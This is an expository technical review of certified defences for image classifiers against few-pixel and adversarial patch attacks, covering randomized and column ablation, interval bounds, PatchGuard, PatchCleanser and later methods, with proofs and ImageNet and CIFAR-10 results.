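### Voting on a few visible pixels

Additive noise also works badly against few-pixel attacks, because the attacker can set the chosen pixels to any value. Cohen and colleagues could certify few ImageNet images against attacks of ℓ2 size 3.0, and even an attack that large can completely rewrite only nine colour values, or three pixels. Levine and Feizi replaced noise with ablation. For each vote, they keep k randomly chosen pixels and replace the others with a special NULL value that means "no information". The base classifier labels the result. If the attacker has changed only a few pixels, most of these copies contain none of the changed pixels.

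To prove the guarantee, let x be the original image with d pixels, counting each colour pixel once, and let x′ differ from it in at most ρ pixels. Write T for the random set of kept positions and p_i(x) for the probability that the base classifier votes for class i. There are C(d,k) ways to choose k positions out of d. At least C(d−ρ,k) of them avoid every changed pixel, so the probability that T includes a changed pixel is at most

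Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ,k) / C(d,k).

Now divide the votes for class i into two parts:

p_i(x) = P(vote for i, T avoids the changes) + P(vote for i, T includes a change).

The same division works for x′. When T avoids the changes, the two ablated images are identical and receive the same vote, so the first part is the same for x and x′. The second part lies between 0 and Δ for both images. The vote share of any class can therefore change by at most Δ:

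|p_i(x′) − p_i(x)| ≤ Δ.

If the winner's share p satisfies p − Δ > 0.5, the winner still has a majority after the attack. The proof does not depend on how much each pixel changes.

With one of four pixels kept, a single changed pixel affects one of the four possible votes, so Δ is 1/4. With two kept, it affects three of the six possible votes and Δ is 1/2. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, of which 45 are kept, and an attacker who changes eight, the chance of avoiding all eight is

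739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.62.

Δ is then about 0.38, so the winning class needs about 88% of the votes. There are more than 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels out of 784, too many to count every vote. Levine and Feizi therefore use Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure, with the same sample sizes and confidence level as for Wasserstein smoothing.

### Encoding a missing pixel

The base classifier needs to distinguish a hidden pixel from a visible one of any colour. Setting hidden pixels to zero would make them black, which is the background colour in MNIST. Levine and Feizi therefore encode each greyscale pixel as two numbers, its brightness s and 1 − s, so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1). The two numbers add up to 1 for every shade, so a hidden pixel, or NULL, can be encoded as (0, 0) without matching any visible pixel. Colour images use six numbers per pixel, two for each colour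 channel.

They also tried a simpler encoding that fills hidden pixels with the average pixel value of the training set. On MNIST the median certificate fell from 8 pixels to 7, and on CIFAR-10 it stayed at 7. Few real pixels have this average grey value, so the network could still mostly distinguish hidden pixels from real ones.

Lee and colleagues, who published a certificate for few-pixel attacks at about the same time, replaced pixels with random values instead of hiding them, so their base classifier could not distinguish genuine pixels from replaced ones. Levine and Feizi estimated how much information this loses for an image of ImageNet size, assuming for simplicity that all images are equally likely. When both methods needed the same vote share to certify one changed value, a copy with hidden pixels carried 116,168 bits of information about the original and a copy with random values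 carried about 50,590.

Median certified robustness on MNIST was 8 pixels with ablation and 4 with Lee and colleagues' method. On ImageNet, the median was 16 pixels with ablation, allowing changes to all three colour channels of each pixel, and one colour channel of one pixel with Lee and colleagues' method.

### What ablation certified and what it cost

The best settings that Levine and Feizi found for each dataset gave these results:

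| Dataset | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

The choice of k is a compromise. On MNIST, keeping 20 pixels gave a clean accuracy of 90.3% and a median certificate of 3, because the base classifier often failed to recognise the digit. Keeping 100 raised accuracy to 98.8%, but the median certificate only to 4. With that many visible pixels, Δ exceeds 0.5 once the attacker changes six, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify robustness to six or more changed pixels.

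On CIFAR-10 the base classifier also memorised its training data, even though it was never trained on a complete image and probably never on the same ablation twice. With 75 pixels kept, it labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. A larger network narrowed the gap only slightly.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack of Schott and colleagues, which needs only the classifier's outputs. They ran it ten times on each of 275 images and again counted abstentions as successes. The median successful attack changed 31 pixels. Schott and colleagues had reported medians of 22 for their best defence and 9 for an ordinary network under the same attack. A better attack could lower the median of 31, as happened with Wasserstein attacks. The certified median of 8 is nearly as large as the 9 pixels needed against the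 ordinary network, so the guarantee covers attacks of a practical size, which the Wasserstein certificates did not.

### Later certificates against few-pixel attacks

Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) compare later methods in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*. Jia and colleagues (2022) kept the ablation scheme but tightened the analysis, which raised the MNIST median from 8 to 10 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divided the pixels into separate fixed groups with one vote each, much as Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation does with training data. Each changed pixel can therefore change only one vote, and the prediction stays the same if the winning class leads by more than twice the number of changed pixels. This method gave a median of 9 pixels, or 12 with a more elaborate way of combining the votes.

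Box-NN, a classifier by Pal and colleagues, stores labelled boxes instead of using voting. Each box gives a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their ranges, and the image gets the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1, so the prediction holds if the attacker changes fewer pixels than half the difference between the image's distance to the nearest box and its distance to the nearest box of another class. The median certificate was 13 pixels on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it was 22, compared with 16 for ablation. Some earlier methods certified more images at small attack sizes, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that boxes are harder to learn on more complicated datasets.

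The fixed groups and the boxes do not require sampling, which still takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. To avoid that computation, *RRISE* (2026) proposes training a second network to predict the vote shares, with a calibration step that provides a high-probability guarantee.

Exact verifiers prove few-pixel robustness for ordinary networks, so the defender does not have to give up accuracy to voting. This is difficult because there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28×28 image. Two verifiers, Calzone and CoVerD, check larger groups of pixels, chosen so that every possible choice lies within at least one group. For example, the triples {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs among pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8.

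These verifiers originally treated every pixel in a group as free to change at once, which made the bounds looser than necessary. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) computed the bounds for an attacker who changes at most t pixels in the group. A linear function reaches its minimum when the attacker picks the t pixels with the largest downward effect, so the calculation is quick. The method made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests.

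*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also allows cases in which only some of the attacked pixels must lie inside a chosen group. One such case can cover many combinations, and the verifier splits it only if the proof fails. At five changed pixels, the tool verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, the type commonly used for images, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier tool. The tests covered MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas randomized ablation also produced certificates on ImageNet.

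Ablation certificates grow with image size only if the base classifier can classify images from a small fraction of their pixels. The largest certifiable attack is about 0.69·d/k pixels, the point at which Δ reaches one half. With 1,000 ImageNet pixels kept, the limit is 34 pixels, or 0.07% of the image. A sticker covering 1% of the image changes about 500 pixels, and only about one ablated copy in 25,000 would contain none of them. Because the pixels under a sticker are next to one another, Levine and Feizi's patch defence keeps a connected strip or block of the image instead of scattered pixels.

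## Structured ablation against adversarial patches

Small-noise and few-pixel attacks usually require the attacker to edit the image after the camera has taken it. An attacker in the physical world can more easily alter the object in front of the camera, for example by putting a sticker on it. Researchers model this as a patch attack, in which the attacker may change pixels in any way within one contiguous region, usually a square. The patch can be visible, since a classifier should still recognize a stop sign with a sticker on it, as people do.

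*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) lists patches that fool image classifiers, hide objects from detection software and defeat face recognition. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites a 2017 patch by Brown and colleagues that works as a printed sticker and does not depend on the image it appears in. The paper also cites LaVAN, a 2018 attack that fits its patch to each image and reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a 42×42 patch on a 299×299 image, about 2% of the pixels.

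Chiang and colleagues also broke the two existing defences. Hayes's digital watermarking blanks out areas where the classification error is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Local gradient smoothing, by Naseer and colleagues, dims areas where brightness changes abruptly. Against 42×42 patches from an attack that ignored the defence, they kept 56% and 78% accuracy on ImageNet, respectively. When Chiang and colleagues designed the attack to account for the defence, accuracy fell to 13% and 14%, even though they restricted the attacker to the corners of the image.

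### Interval bounds for every patch position

Chiang and colleagues, most of them also at Maryland, then built the first certified defence against patches. They used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values for each pixel through the network. Methods of this kind fail against shifted intensity, but a patch changes only the pixels it covers. For a given patch position, those pixels range from 0 to 1 and all the others keep their exact values.

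If pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a unit in the first layer computes 3a − 2b + c, where pixels a and b lie under the patch and c is fixed at 0.5, the unit's value must lie between −1.5 and 3.5. If a layer computes Wx + d and its input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, its output ranges have midpoints Wμ + d and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, to the two ends of a range gives the range of the function's output. The last layer gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each class. If the lowest score of the correct class is above the highest score of every other class, no patch in that position can change the prediction.

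The ranges are usually wider than necessary because they are computed as if each layer's inputs varied independently. If two units both carry the value a, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network on its worst-case scores, which pushes it towards weights that keep the ranges narrow.

The method is slow mainly because each possible patch position needs its own pass through the network. A 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions in a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, and a 42×42 patch has 66,564 in a 299×299 image. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training their largest CIFAR-10 network on all positions would take almost 15 days. They instead trained it on 20 random positions per step, which took 15.4 hours on one graphics card, and checked every position only when issuing certificates. With ordinary training,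 this network had a clean accuracy of about 89%. After certified training against 5×5 patches, its clean accuracy was 47.8% and its certified accuracy was 30.3%.

The certificates held up fairly well for other shapes. Chiang and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 network on lines, diamonds, parallelograms and rectangles of about 25 pixels each, and certified accuracy stayed between 25.1% and 30.7%. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines. They wrote that the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet, and *PatchGuard* (2020), a later patch defence, lists it as computationally infeasible on that dataset.

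### Why scattered pixels cannot certify a patch

Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation already worked on ImageNet, and in principle it covers patches too. A 5×5 patch changes 25 pixels, so a certificate for any 25 changed pixels includes it. But on MNIST, with the 45 visible pixels that gave the best results against few-pixel attacks, the probability that a vote includes at least one changed pixel is

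Δ = 1 − C(759,45) / C(784,45) ≈ 0.78.

The winning class would need more than a 0.5 + 0.78 = 1.28 share of the votes, so even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

Keeping fewer pixels reduces Δ, which drops below one half at 21 pixels, but by then the base classifier sees too little of the image. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi measured 90.4% clean accuracy and 0.1% certified accuracy with 20 visible pixels. The best certified accuracy they found was 7.6%, with five visible pixels and 32.4% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they certified 13.3% of images with 25 visible pixels and none with 50 or more.

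Scattered pixels are a bad choice against patches because each one is a separate chance to land on the patch. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8×8 image and a 3×3 patch. Four pixels chosen at random include part of the patch 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block, which also has four pixels, overlaps it in only 16 of 64 positions, or 25%.

### Counting the votes a patch can touch

In Levine and Feizi's structured ablation, the base classifier bases each vote on one part of the image. One version uses a square block s pixels wide, and the other uses a column s pixels wide that runs the full height of the image. The rest of the image is set to the NULL value from randomized ablation. Columns wrap around from the right edge to the left, so an image w pixels wide has w column positions. Without wrapping, a patch in the centre would appear in more votes than one at the edge. Blocks also wrap,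 so an image of height h has h·w block positions. The base classifier votes once for each position, and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes.

Suppose a patch covers columns 11 to 15 and each vote uses four adjacent columns. The vote that starts at column 7 sees columns 7 to 10 and misses the patch. The votes that start at columns 8 to 15 all see part of it, and the vote that starts at 16 misses it again. The patch therefore touches eight votes. In general, a patch m pixels wide that starts at column i touches the votes that start anywhere from i − s + 1 to i + m − 1, which makes

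m + s − 1 votes.

A block intersects the patch only if the two overlap both horizontally and vertically. There are m + s − 1 such positions in each direction, so the patch can affect (m + s − 1)² votes.

All other votes come from identical ablated images before and after the attack, so they cannot change. At worst, the attacker moves every touched vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two each time. Write n_c for the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ for the votes of any other class c′. With columns, the prediction is certified if

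n_c > n_c′ + 2(m + s − 1) for every other class c′.

With blocks, the margin must be greater than 2(m + s − 1)², or equal to it if the winner has the lower class number, because Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of that class.

Column ablation produces 32 votes on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide. If the columns are four pixels wide, a 5×5 patch can affect 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of those votes. Certification therefore requires the winning class to lead by more than 16 votes, or by exactly 16 if ties are broken in its favor. With 12×12 blocks, the patch can affect the same fraction of votes, 16² = 256 of 1,024.

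For ImageNet, Levine and Feizi used 42×42 patches and columns 25 pixels wide. *PatchGuard*, which reuses their network, gives the visible region as 25×299 pixels, so there are 299 votes. The patch can affect 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 of them, so the required margin is 132.

The vote does not depend on the patch size, so the same votes can be used to check for a certificate at any width. On CIFAR-10 with four-pixel columns, a unanimous vote certifies against any patch up to 12 pixels wide, because a 12-pixel patch can affect 15 votes and certification requires a margin of 30. Chiang and colleagues instead trained a separate network for each patch size.

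The column proof also doesn't depend on the patch's height, so it covers any change within m adjacent columns, including a strip from the top of the image to the bottom or several stickers one above another. On ImageNet, a full-height strip 42 pixels wide has 12,558 pixels, about seven times as many as the square patch. But a strip one pixel high that runs across the whole image touches every column, so it can affect every vote and prevent certification. Levine and Feizi can certify against such strips by using rows instead of columns, but then they can't certify against tall ones.

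Two patches separated horizontally can also defeat the certificate. On CIFAR-10, two such 5×5 patches can touch 16 of the 32 votes, enough to turn a unanimous vote into a tie. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises this kind of objection for medical images, where artifacts may be irregular or spread over several regions.

### What exact counting gains

Randomized ablation has to sample its votes because there are too many ways to choose scattered pixels. Column ablation has only 32 possible votes per CIFAR-10 image, so Levine and Feizi count them all and call the method derandomized. Their certificate holds with certainty instead of 95% or 99.9% confidence. The method also takes far less computation, since randomized ablation needs 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network for each image.

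Exact counts also allow a weaker condition for certification, which compares the winner with the actual runner-up. With sampled votes, Levine and Feizi had followed Cohen and colleagues in bounding only the winner's share and assigning all remaining votes to one rival. Suppose the winner gets 20 of the 32 CIFAR-10 votes, the runner-up gets 3, and the other classes share the remaining nine. The true margin of 17 is enough for a certificate, but the one-rival assumption gives a margin of only 20 − 12 = 8, which is not.

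Levine and Feizi measured the effect of exact counting by running the same column method with sampled votes, using the same sample sizes as for randomized ablation. On CIFAR-10 images held out for validation, the best certified accuracy was 50.4% with sampling and 58.1% with exact counting. Part of this gain could have come from a voting threshold that only the exact version used, but exact counting still reached 57.4% without it. Sampling error can explain little of the difference, because with 10,000 samples the lower bound is typically less than one percentage point below the true share, while one vote out of 32 is about three points. Most of the gain therefore comes from counting each rival class's votes separately.

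The base classifier gives each class a score, with the scores adding up to 1, and votes for every class whose score is above a threshold θ, for instance 0.3. If no score is above θ, it abstains. It can also vote for several classes at the same position, which may help on ImageNet, where the correct class is often among the classifier's top few choices but not the first. The proof still works because a position the patch touches can change each class's count by at most one. Abstaining would not help if votes were sampled and a single rival class were assumed, because each abstention would count for the rival.

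Abstaining matters most on MNIST, where the columns near the edges of an image are often entirely black. If a patch can change 6 of the 28 votes, the winner needs a margin of more than 12. When 18 columns show part of the digit and vote correctly but the ten blank columns vote for the same wrong class, the margin is only 8, and it rises to 18 if the blank columns abstain. In Levine and Feizi's validation results, the best certified accuracy was 16.3% with sampling, 22.2% with exact counting and a forced choice, and 53.2% with exact counting and θ = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 the threshold added less than one percentage point, presumably because few columns of a photograph are blank.

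### Certified accuracy in 2020

Levine and Feizi compared their best results with those of Chiang and colleagues. Each cell below gives certified accuracy, with the clean accuracy of the same classifier in brackets:

| Dataset and patch | Interval bounds | Structured ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.4% (96.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.6% (83.8%) |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | none | 13.9% (44.6%) |

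On CIFAR-10, structured ablation nearly doubled certified accuracy and raised clean accuracy by 36 points. It also trained faster, taking 2.5 hours on one graphics card compared with 15.4.

On MNIST the older method certified eight percentage points more, though its clean accuracy was lower and it took 8.4 hours to train instead of one. Chiang and colleagues had found the same pattern on the two datasets with few-pixel attacks. For ten changed pixels, a version of their interval method certified 86.8% of MNIST images and randomized ablation certified 29.2%, but on CIFAR-10 the interval method certified 25.6% and randomized ablation 45.0%. This is probably because small networks can recognise digits, and interval bounds lose less precision when there are few layers. Voting methods can use a large network, which matters more for photographs.

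The width of the columns determines how much clean accuracy the defender gives up. Levine and Feizi report these CIFAR-10 validation results for 5×5 patches and θ = 0.3:

| Column width | Votes touched, of 32 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

The widest column they could use was 11 pixels, since at 12 the patch could affect half the votes. At 11 pixels, clean accuracy was within a point of the 93.0% they had reported for an ordinary network in their work on randomized ablation, and the classifier still certified far more images than Chiang and colleagues' network. A defender who expects attacks to be rare might prefer these wide columns, even though they don't give the highest certified accuracy.

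Columns also did better than blocks and rows. On the CIFAR-10 validation images, the best certified accuracy was 58.1% for columns and 56.1% for blocks. On the MNIST validation images, it was 53.2% for columns and 45.3% for rows. In the MNIST comparison of columns and blocks, the base classifier was correct much more often when shown a column, even though a column had slightly fewer pixels than a block. This may be because a full-height column usually crosses the object, while a block can easily land on the background.

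Levine and Feizi also tried using two or more regions per vote on MNIST, chosen from a fixed grid so that they never overlap. A grid of 4×4 blocks divides the image into 49 squares, and a 5×5 patch overlaps at most four of them, so it touches at most 186 of the 1,176 possible pairs of squares, or 16%. In an early version of the paper, using pairs of blocks certified 43.5% of images, slightly less than the best single block at 44.0%, and using two columns also did worse than using one.

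### Attacks on the column classifier

Levine and Feizi also attacked the column classifier with patches. As in their Wasserstein tests, they attacked the average of the base classifier's scores and checked the result against the actual vote. Here they averaged over all columns and checked after every step. For each image, the attack started from 80 random patches and improved each one over 150 steps.

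They also ran an ℓ∞ attack, which changes every pixel slightly. The column certificate does not cover this attack, because altering every column can affect all 32 votes. Any remaining accuracy is therefore only an empirical result, which a stronger attack could reduce, as Wu and colleagues showed for Wasserstein attacks.

### The cost on ImageNet

On ImageNet, structured ablation with columns had a certified accuracy of 13.9%, about the same as the 14% that local gradient smoothing kept under Chiang and colleagues' attack. That attack could place patches only in the corners, whereas the certified accuracy holds for any patch of that size, anywhere in the image. But the column method classified 44.6% of clean images correctly, compared with 71% for local gradient smoothing.

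Some of that loss probably came from training choices. Levine and Feizi tried only one column width on ImageNet, chosen by scaling up the best widths from the smaller datasets. *PatchGuard* independently re-ran their defence and found nearly the same results, with 44.4% clean accuracy and 14.0% certified accuracy for patches covering 2% of the image. Certified accuracy was 17.7% for 1% patches and 11.2% for 3% patches. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) later found that the same type of network could reach considerably higher certified accuracy if training stopped at the right point.

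The number of votes also makes prediction slow on large images, because even a plain prediction requires classifying every column. Levine and Feizi needed about 0.006 seconds of GPU time per image on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 seconds on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues found that column smoothing took 149.5 seconds for 1,024 ImageNet images, compared with 0.67 seconds for an ordinary network of the same kind.

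Reviewers disagreed about how much *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* contributed. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2020), a machine-learning conference, one reviewer called both theorems "simple counting arguments" and saw the method as a marginal change to randomized ablation. Another thought the mathematical simplicity might be an advantage, and a third called the method impractical because of the accuracy it lost on ImageNet. The third reviewer's objection was more serious for anyone who wanted to use the defence. Salman and colleagues later reduced both the accuracy loss and the computing time by replacing the base classifier.

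## Later patch certificates and what they assume about real stickers

Levine and Feizi's column classifier needed hundreds of passes through its network for each ImageNet image, and it classified fewer than half of the unattacked images correctly. Later certificates eliminated most of those passes and most of the loss in accuracy.

### Limiting the evidence from small regions

Two defences from 2020, Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard, get all their evidence from a single pass through the network. Both can use BagNet, an image classifier that scores many small square regions separately and averages the scores. If each region is 17 pixels wide and neighbouring regions start eight pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels wide overlaps at most six regions in each direction, or 36 in total. The scores of all other regions stay the same.

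Unlike a vote, a region's score has no natural limit, so a patch could outweigh the rest of the image by corrupting a single region. Clipped BagNet, by Zhang and colleagues, restricts each score to a fixed range. If that range were 0 to 1, each corrupted region could take at most 1 from the winner's total and add at most 1 to a rival's. A class that led by more than 72 would therefore still win after a patch corrupted 36 regions.

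For each class, PatchGuard counts negative scores as zero, removes the 6×6 window of regions with the most evidence for that class, and adds up the remaining scores unchanged. Suppose a patch corrupts only the scores in a window W, and let E be a wrong class's total evidence outside W. The window removed for that class holds at least as much evidence as W, so the class's final score is at most E, however much evidence the attacker adds. For the correct class, the attacker can at worst erase all the evidence in W, after which PatchGuard removes a second window. The prediction is certified if the correct class still has more than E for every wrong class and every position of W.

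### Transformers that skip the blank pixels

Salman and colleagues kept the column vote and its certificate but replaced the network with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. All tokens exchange information from the first layer on. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and gradually connects distant ones, so it uses much of its computation on the blank area around a column.

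Salman and colleagues drop every token whose square is entirely blank. With squares 16 pixels wide, a 224×224 image has 196 tokens, and a column 19 pixels wide touches only 28 or 42 of them. The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so accuracy barely changes. Their largest transformer classified 1,024 images in 31.5 seconds, compared with 694.5 seconds for a large convolutional network used in the same way. The transformer had 69.3% clean accuracy and 38.3% certified accuracy against 32×32 patches, compared with 61.4% and 28.1% for the convolutional network. Counting only every tenth column cut the transformer's time to 3.2 seconds and lowered its certified accuracy to 36.9%.

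Widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy almost unchanged. The same transformer without the defence scored 81.8%, so the defence still lowered clean accuracy by more than eight points.

### Hiding the patch with two masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) removed most of the remaining loss of accuracy by covering a small part of the image instead of most of it. The defender chooses a set of masks such that any permitted patch lies entirely under at least one. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions in each direction, the spacing between masks is s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and each mask is p + s − 1 pixels wide. With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the spacing is 33 and the defender uses 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. Each hides about 8% of the image, leaving the rest visible to an ordinary classifier.

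PatchCleanser first classifies the image under each of 36 masks. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and adds every possible second mask in turn. If all the two-mask images for one of these first masks get the same minority label as that mask alone, it returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

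An image is certified if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch:

- Some first mask hides the patch completely, so the correct label appears at least once in the first round and a unanimous wrong answer is impossible.
- A wrong minority label fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
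- If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that hides the patch passes the second round, because every second mask then falls on an image without a patch.
- If the correct label is in the majority, no wrong minority label can pass, so PatchCleanser returns the correct label by default.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier's design, so any gain in the classifier's tolerance to masks raises the share of images that can be certified. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) keeps the certificate and changes how the classifier is trained.

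### Accuracy at the same patch size

The table gives ImageNet results for one square patch covering 2% of the image, or 32×32 pixels at the usual resolution. The figures for Clipped BagNet, structured ablation and PatchGuard come from Xiang and colleagues' comparison.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet (2020) | 49.5% | 7.1% |
| Structured ablation (2020) | 44.4% | 14.0% |
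| PatchGuard (2020) | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Smoothed vision transformer (2021) | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout (as reported in 2025) | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask (2025) | 84.5% | 75.5%, disputable |
| MRCert (2026) | 81.3% | 39.5%, plus proofs for attacked images |

PatchCleanser certified more images than any of the 2020 defences classified correctly without an attack. It took 672 milliseconds per image, compared with 44 for PatchGuard and 4,740 for structured ablation. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified only 44.3% of images.

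The highest figure in the table comes from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which also supplies the figure for MSGreedyCutout. CertMask labels copies of the image under one round of masks, placed so that k masks hide any given patch. If the labels disagree and one appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most frequent one. The paper's theorems establish how many masks cover each patch, but not that this rule picks the right label. With k = 6, the six copies in which the patch is hidden give the correct label, but the attacker may influence all the others. If one of those also gives the correct label and exactly six give the same wrong one, the correct label appears seven times and the rule returns the wrong label.

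A single round of masks does support a weaker guarantee, certified detection. If the clean image keeps its label under every mask, any patch that changes the label also causes a disagreement, which sets off an alarm. Xiang and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of Minority Reports, a detector of this kind, at 74.3%, close to CertMask's figure. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector that could certify almost all the images it classified correctly. An attacker can still set off the alarm at will, which is a serious problem for a car with no human driver to take over.

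### Guarantees tuned to one patch size

Salman and colleagues call PatchGuard's guarantees brittle. The 26.0% in the table is for a model set up for 2% patches, and its certified accuracy against any larger patch is zero. If a patch reaches seven regions across and PatchGuard removes six, the attacker can put unlimited evidence into the seventh. With a column vote, certified accuracy falls only gradually as patches get wider.

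PatchCleanser depends on the patch size in the same way, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating it undermines the defence. Overestimating it does less harm. Masks built for 64×64 patches also hide every smaller patch, and certify 46.1% of images, compared with 62.1% for masks built for 32×32. Even masks for 112×112 patches, a quarter of the image, kept clean accuracy above 80% and certified 20.5%. Overestimating the size hurts PatchGuard more, because its clean accuracy drops as the assumed patch grows, as *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) found.

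The criticism about brittleness therefore matters most when a defender tunes a model to the test patch and reports the result as general robustness. For PatchCleanser, choosing a large patch size in advance addresses this, but quadrupling the patch area lowers its certified accuracy by 16 points.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, object that a real defender cannot know the patch's size. They estimate it from the attacked image by starting with masks as large as a quarter of the image and shrinking them until no mask restores a consistent label. The estimate relies on any visible pixel of the patch being enough to fool the classifier. An attacker could design a patch that works only when most of it shows, so the search would settle on masks that are too small.

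### One square on a screen and stickers in the street

Salman and colleagues list physical attacks that include stickers, graffiti, specially made glasses and printed clothing. If a traffic sign 75 cm wide fills the image, a 32-pixel patch (one seventh of the image's width) corresponds to a sticker about 11 cm wide. A 64-pixel patch corresponds to a 21 cm sticker and a 112-pixel patch to a 37 cm one. The sizes researchers usually test are therefore realistic for a small sticker, but not for graffiti across the sign.

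Traffic signs are also harder to classify under masks than ImageNet results suggest. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of German traffic signs with two ordinarily trained networks, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training on masked signs raised this to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. All the patches were digital, and certifying one image took 666 passes, one for each pair of masks.

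Two stickers side by side weaken the column certificate on ImageNet as they do on CIFAR-10. With 19-pixel columns, two 32-pixel patches can touch 100 of the 224 votes. PatchCleanser can handle two patches by using pairs of masks wherever it used one, so certification has to check four masks at a time. With 36 masks, there are 82,251 such combinations. On 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% against two 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch. For larger patches, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *MRCert* that neither PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, nor a recent voting defence certified any 224×224 image against two 48×48 patches.

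**Irregular shapes.** A certificate for a square patch also covers any shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker need not change every pixel in it. Long, thin shapes such as a spectacle frame are harder to cover. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels, Xiang and colleagues used masks for six rectangles, from 5×224 to 224×5, and proved that every such rectangle fits inside one of the six. Certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for 1% squares to 49.8%. Even these masks don't cover a thin diagonal line across the whole image, and the voting certificates also fail because the line touches every column and every row.

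A physical attacker needs a pattern that still works when the camera sees it from the side, but the certificates hold for any pattern as long as the sticker stays within the assumed size in the image. Each certificate applies to only one image, so a car driving past a sign needs a new one for every frame, and certified accuracy on a test set does not measure how many signs are safe from every angle. According to Salman and colleagues, a randomized-cropping defence by Lin and colleagues gives better guarantees when the attacker also transforms the patch, with roughly the same accuracy as structured ablation.

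**Changes outside the patch.** The certificate compares the scene with and without the sticker in the same light, so evening light alone is not a problem. But a glossy sticker can reflect light onto the sign, and a bright one can make the camera darken the whole picture. Every masked image and every column then contains altered pixels, and neither proof applies. Larger masks can cover a small shadow beside the sticker, though they lower certified accuracy, as described above. None of these certificates covers a change in exposure.

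PatchCleanser computes its certificate from the image without the sticker, which a deployed camera may never see. If a patch has fooled the classifier, the unmasked image gets the wrong label while the copy with the patch hidden gets the right one, so the check fails on the attacked image. Zhou and colleagues prove that this happens for every successful attack on a certified image. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label, but it cannot issue a proof for the picture it received. A column vote can, because the sticker-free scene differs from that picture by only one patch.

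Zhou and colleagues' own defence, MRCert, uses up to four masks to produce such proofs. They attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, and the undefended classifier got all of them wrong. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% of the images but certified none, while MRCert recovered 49.0% and certified 24.8%.

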